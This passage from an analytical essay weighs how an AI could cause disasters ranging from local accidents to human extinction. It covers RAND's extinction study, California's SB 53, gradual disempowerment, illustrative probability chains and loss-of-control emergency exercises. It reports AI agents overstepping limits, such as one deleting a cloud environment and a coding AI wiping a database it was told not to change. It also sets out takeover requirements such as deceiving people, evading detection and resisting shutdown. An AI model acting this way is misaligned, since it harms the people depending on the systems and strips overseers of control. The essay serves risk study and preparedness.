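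This dependence protects people only against an AI that plans ahead and understands what it depends on. It does not deter an AI from causing a disaster by mistake, just as it did not deter Kiro from deleting the cloud environment. It also does not deter a person who uses AI to attack a city's water supply. An AI might also have a goal that it could complete before the power ran out, or one that did not require it to survive.

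An AI that depends on human workers could still do a great deal of harm short of extinction. If it needed tens of millions of workers, it would not need all eight billion people, although providing those workers with food, medicine and transport would take many more people. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work.

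An AI could also wait until robots had replaced the workers, as the one in *AI 2027* does. Waiting is risky because the AI's developers may discover its aims or replace it with another model.

Keeping some people at work would be quicker than replacing them all with robots. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. He hopes people would refuse. Workers could stop the AI by staying at home, but only if enough of them did so together and the AI could not easily replace or threaten them.

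To coerce tens of millions of workers in mines, factories and power stations around the world, an AI would need something like a government, with police and a way to feed everyone. Cotra worries about the point at which it would need only thousands or hundreds of people, because it could then rely on a small group of willing or frightened helpers. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain, count the people it still needs, and track how quickly that number falls.

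## How likely is the whole chain, and how much harm could it do?

Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that an AI system gets from network access to a catastrophe, and that chance depends on how severe the catastrophe is. An AI could flood a pump house with a login and one wrong command, but to kill everyone it would have to reach people on remote islands and in polar research stations, and keep working after the power stations had lost their staff.

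### Four sizes of harm

A local accident has the fewest requirements. An AI only has to have permission to operate some equipment and misjudge what a command will do, as when Claude disabled Forescout's PLC on a test bench. Mass casualties require equipment or a substance that can hurt many people at once, safeguards that fail, and too little time for people to escape or intervene. Harm on that scale would usually be intended by a person or an AI, though an AI running a chemical plant could conceivably cause it by mistake.

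Humans could lose power to an AI without mass death. The AI would need lasting control of things that governments control now, such as money, police and weapons, and people would have to be unable to take it back. They might then live under its rule for centuries. Extinction means the death of everyone, including people who live far from any equipment an AI could use. It could happen without an AI ever governing anyone, for example if the AI started a deadly enough pandemic.

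Sienicki and Sienicki add irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild a civilisation with much of a future. They stress that any claim that the harm would be permanent has to be argued separately. A financial crash, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster does not automatically kill everyone, because people live in very different places and some adapt.

Few accounts of losing control of AI are specific about the damage. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough to put a cost on. They sort such events into three degrees:

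- deviation, which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain;
- bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain;
- strict loss of control, which is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as extinction.

They set the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for a national-level event. The 12 concrete scenarios cost between $30 billion and $550 trillion, so even the least costly is about 20 times that threshold. Four of them end in extinction. Writers seem to have worked out the consequences of disasters more fully than those of the smaller failures that would probably come first.

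Money is also a poor measure of lost power. Stix and colleagues use one cost estimate to measure both how severe a scenario is and how hard it is to stop. A permanent but prosperous AI dictatorship might cost very little. They leave gradual loss of human power out of their study because it is so uncertain.

### Where California draws the line

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, sets a much lower threshold. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

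- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The French supermarket attack would have fallen far short of this threshold, even if an AI had carried it out alone. If each of the roughly 500 shops had lost €220,000, the higher of the two published figures, the total would be about €110 million.

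Because of the second condition, the definition does not seem to cover a case where a person uses an AI model to sabotage a waterworks, supervises every step closely and kills 60 people. The model in that case has human oversight, obeys its user and helps with none of the listed weapons. Yet a human attacker with AI help is the threat with the most evidence behind it.

Developers must report some incidents that fall far below the catastrophic threshold. If loss of control of a model causes any death or bodily injury, the developer must tell the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

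*SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that amendments narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm. Suppose a model got into a plant's controls and the safety system shut the plant down before anyone was hurt. The developer would probably not have to report this unless the model had also deceived the developer, although engineers could learn a great deal from the incident.

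### RAND looks for an extinction scenario

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, covers only the worst outcome, human extinction, and excludes the collapse of society. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

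The team first considered nuclear war, and thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to irradiate all the usable farmland. Burning the areas with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Even a pandemic that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 3,000, it would have to kill about 99.99996%. But survivors would have to find each other and feed themselves, and at a 99.99% death rate, a city of a million people would have only a hundred left.

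The RAND team still considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill them afterwards. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion about this scenario, "we cannot rule out the possibility."

The third scenario was geoengineering, meaning deliberate heating of the planet. The team argues that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide, and the team concedes that enough of them would be a true extinction threat. They call this a potential falsification of their hypothesis, but add that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental. The AI would have to run chemical production on a huge scale and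 hide it from international monitors, which is even harder than hiding Timothy Lee's robot factory.

In all three scenarios, the team thinks an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these four abilities would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. Today's systems have shown parts of the second and third abilities in tests and small incidents, but they are far from the fourth. Vermeer still thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

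The study is more convincing about its three scenarios than about AI in general. A convincing extinction scenario may exist even if three researchers couldn't describe one, and their geoengineering scenario arguably was convincing, apart from the unclear role of AI. According to passages from the study quoted in The Sociable, a real adversary might also combine methods, for example by firing nuclear weapons at the survivors of a pandemic. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity could survive the attack and still die out later.

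The first requirement is disputed too. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophic risk from AI does not require an explicit intention to harm humanity. Both views can be right in different situations. An AI that had to hunt down isolated survivors would be very unlikely to do so by accident. But an AI that already controlled the world's land and industry could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of its other activities, much as people have wiped out many species without intending to.

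### Does an AI have to kill everyone directly?

In its reply to the study, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory asks why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It also doubts that people can predict the plans of something much cleverer than they are. This is the chess argument again, and it has the same weakness of not giving a mechanism.

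Its main objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. The Observatory calculates that these deaths amounted to roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then bring about extinction by any means and at any pace it chose. It might not need much violence if it could manipulate the media and pay people to do its work.

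The comparison shows that controlling people takes far fewer deaths than exterminating them. But the percentage makes conquest look too easy. It leaves out the other casualties of the invasion, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could bomb another city the next day. An AI would need comparable force before its threats worked, and how it would get that force is the least detailed part of the takeover accounts. On the other hand, Allied armies freed the Netherlands five years later, and nobody outside would be left to help if an AI controlled every country.

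One commenter objected that the reply changes the question, since RAND had deliberately studied ways of causing extinction, and asked for a concrete counterexample. Another answered that a ruler could order part of a population to make weapons and use them on the rest, without needing to hurry. This route to extinction begins after the AI has taken control, so it does not explain how the AI would take control.

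The Observatory also makes a simpler point that doesn't depend on believing in an AI takeover. According to its reply, RAND considered two of its three nuclear routes serious risks, namely deceiving the people who can order the use of nuclear weapons and gaining unauthorised control of nuclear systems. RAND dropped them as extinction threats only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. Likewise, a pandemic that left 800,000 people alive would fall short of extinction but would have killed more than eight billion. RAND was asking about extinction, so its result should give little reassurance to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

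Vermeer wants governments to act, but he opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest warming gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that researchers have limited resources and should address more urgent harms from AI first. Physical safeguards often make this choice easier because one device can protect against several threats. For example, a float switch with no network link stops an overflow whether a criminal, a software fault or a rogue AI left the pump running.

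### Five steps at 50% each

Published estimates of the chance of extinction differ widely. Vermeer writes that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing it by 2100 between 0 and 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Nobody can check these figures against past cases, and readers can't tell from a single percentage which steps its author had in mind.

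A calculation with invented numbers cannot settle who is right, but it can show why people who agree about each step may disagree about the total. The intruder at the pump has five steps to get through: access, authority, understanding, safeguards and time. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance at each step once it has passed the ones before. Its chance of completing all five is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%.

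Leaving out the safeguards and multiplying only the other four steps would give 6%, twice the five-step estimate. If the forgotten step had only a 5% chance of success, the estimate would be 20 times too high. Critics who look for missing steps in a threat model are therefore right that one omission can greatly change the estimate.

Suppose the AI has four such routes, perhaps one each through connected machinery, people, robots and authority that an institution has given it. If the routes are independent, each fails about 97% of the time, and all four fail about 88% of the time, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 12%. Proving that one route is impossible lowers this only to about 9%.

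Both calculations assume that success at one step reveals nothing about the AI's chances elsewhere, which is probably as wrong here as it was for the laboratory tests. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI becomes very capable, in which case it has a 90% chance at every step. Otherwise, it has a 33% chance at every step. Each step still has an average chance of about 50%, because 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.33 ≈ 0.5. But the chance of completing a single chain is now

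0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.33⁵ ≈ 18%.

Almost all of the 18% comes from the case where AI becomes very capable, which has a 30% chance. A very capable AI completes the chain 59% of the time, and a less capable one less than half a per cent of the time. Leaving out a step also matters much less than before, because it raises the estimate only from 18% to 20%. If there are four routes that share only the AI's capability, the chance that at least one is completed is about 30%, roughly the same as the chance that AI becomes very capable.

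People who think the chain is very unlikely often reason as in the first calculation, while people who expect a superintelligence to find a way reason as in the last. Which calculation is closer to the truth depends on whether the same ability solves every step. A more capable model would probably be better at breaking into networks, understanding equipment and deceiving operators, so a threat model that skips one of these may still be roughly right. But greater intelligence would not connect an isolated float switch to the network or instantly supply robots that nobody has built. The 90% does not apply to a threat model that leaves out an obstacle of this kind, and the omission matters a great deal.

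By the same arithmetic, defenders gain more from blocking a step that every route shares than from blocking one that only a single route needs. Suppose all four routes in the independent example require the AI to go unnoticed for the same period, and the chance of this is 50%. Sharing that step only lowers the total from 12% to 11%. But if better monitoring cut the chance of going unnoticed to 10%, the total would fall to about 2%. The same cut to a step that only one route needs would leave the total at about 10%.

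The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as described in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), found that the AI systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Several of these abilities would probably improve together, as in the last calculation. The Safety Report came out before the strongest current models, so its reassurance about "today's systems" is already somewhat out of date.

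### Control that people hand over

If a water company puts an AI in charge of its pump, only three of the five steps in the invented example remain, and the chance of completing the chain rises from 3% to 12.5%. Even a careful company could do this, because the AI may for years save money and run the pump better than a tired operator would.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a long series of such decisions could end in an existential catastrophe. Institutions serve people partly because laws and votes force them to, and partly because they need people to do the work. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers has to keep enough of them reasonably content. If AI supplied all three, the government could neglect its citizens with much less harm to itself, even if nobody changed the law.

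This could happen without any single great advance in AI. It also requires no plan by an AI, because each company and ministry could follow its own incentives. RAND's four requirements therefore don't apply. An AI does not need to deceive people to get authority they offer it, and it does not need to be self-sufficient if human workers still maintain the machines. People would lose power as a result, but it would take a further argument to show that this would lead to extinction.

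*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanism behind two accounts of this kind and points out that such accounts assume, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled, or a bad accident turned the public against AI, institutions might take back some of their authority. The obvious reply is that taking it back gets harder every year, because a company that returns to human operators has to hire people its competitors do without, and by then few people may know how to do the job.

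There is some small-scale evidence for this, such as CISA's warning that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills for manual operation. But losing the ability to run a pump by hand is far less serious than losing influence over a government. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest distinguishing ordinary delegation from the dangerous kind by whether people still have control, meaning they can make effective decisions, replace the AI, and revise the arrangement through working institutions. Researchers could check all three in a particular utility or ministry, which makes this route easier to study than a secret takeover.

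Stix and colleagues are more pessimistic. They expect economic and strategic pressure to lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources and permissions to cause loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be an AI with aims its developers did not intend, or a malfunction. Malfunctions would remain a danger even if developers learned to give AI exactly the aims they wanted.

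They consider it highly unlikely that society would never encounter a threat of this kind. This claim is weaker than it may seem because it sets no time limit. Even a constant 2% chance each year means a 64% chance over 50 years, and they give no estimate for any particular year. The claim also covers threats that people contain, which are very different from one that ends in extinction.

The practical advice from Stix and colleagues does not depend on the forecast. They concentrate on where people use an AI, what it can affect and what people allow it to do, because researchers understand too little about which of its abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. For example, a water company could let an AI read the level in its tank but give it no means of starting the pump. That restriction works whether the AI behaves well or badly, unless it persuades somebody to lift the restriction.

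### Who would declare an emergency?

Officials have not agreed on when an AI failure becomes an emergency. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report also requires that they have no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues mention a coding AI that wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing. That incident arguably fits the first definition but not the second. A government that used the first definition would be declaring emergencies all the time, but if it waited until the second was met, it might act too late.

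*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found that companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for an emergency response. Detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The study also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. It recommends a shared definition of loss of control, regular drills and protection for whistleblowers, and says governments should consider mandatory reporting.

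RAND has simulated such emergencies with people playing senior American officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which groups of 10 to 16 had two hours to advise the president during a massive cyberattack that nobody could trace. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's networks. The agents had taken control of robots, drones, and water and power systems.

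Across four runs of RAND's exercise, participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They wanted experts who could analyse an AI quickly, secure backup systems for infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. RAND wrote the AI's success into the scenario, so the exercise isn't evidence that an AI could do any of this. It does suggest that a government could easily waste the first week or retaliate against the wrong country.

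European officials had similar trouble with a more ordinary simulated crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. Participants spent time debating whether this was a national crisis instead of responding to it. They could not assess the model independently and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them.

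The officials also knew that acting against FlowGPT's developer would mean admitting their own mistake and damaging a strategic asset. They hesitated for ordinary political reasons, without any AI manipulating them. Those reasons would presumably be stronger if hospitals and power companies depended on the model too.

Real-world preparation is at an early stage. According to CNAS (2025), an American think tank, the US government's AI Action Plan is ambitious but leaves gaps in coverage and open questions about who has the authority to act. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, found extensive work on preventing loss of control but very little on what to do afterwards. His framework combines containing and neutralising the AI with resilience, meaning preparing infrastructure and institutions so that the incident does less harm.

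*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic last resorts: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools for use against the rogue system. The first two would also disrupt recovery, because crews who have to run substations and pumps by hand need radios, vehicles and some way to find out where to go. A government that had not protected these in advance might do more damage with its response than the AI had done, and it would have to decide while still unsure who was attacking.
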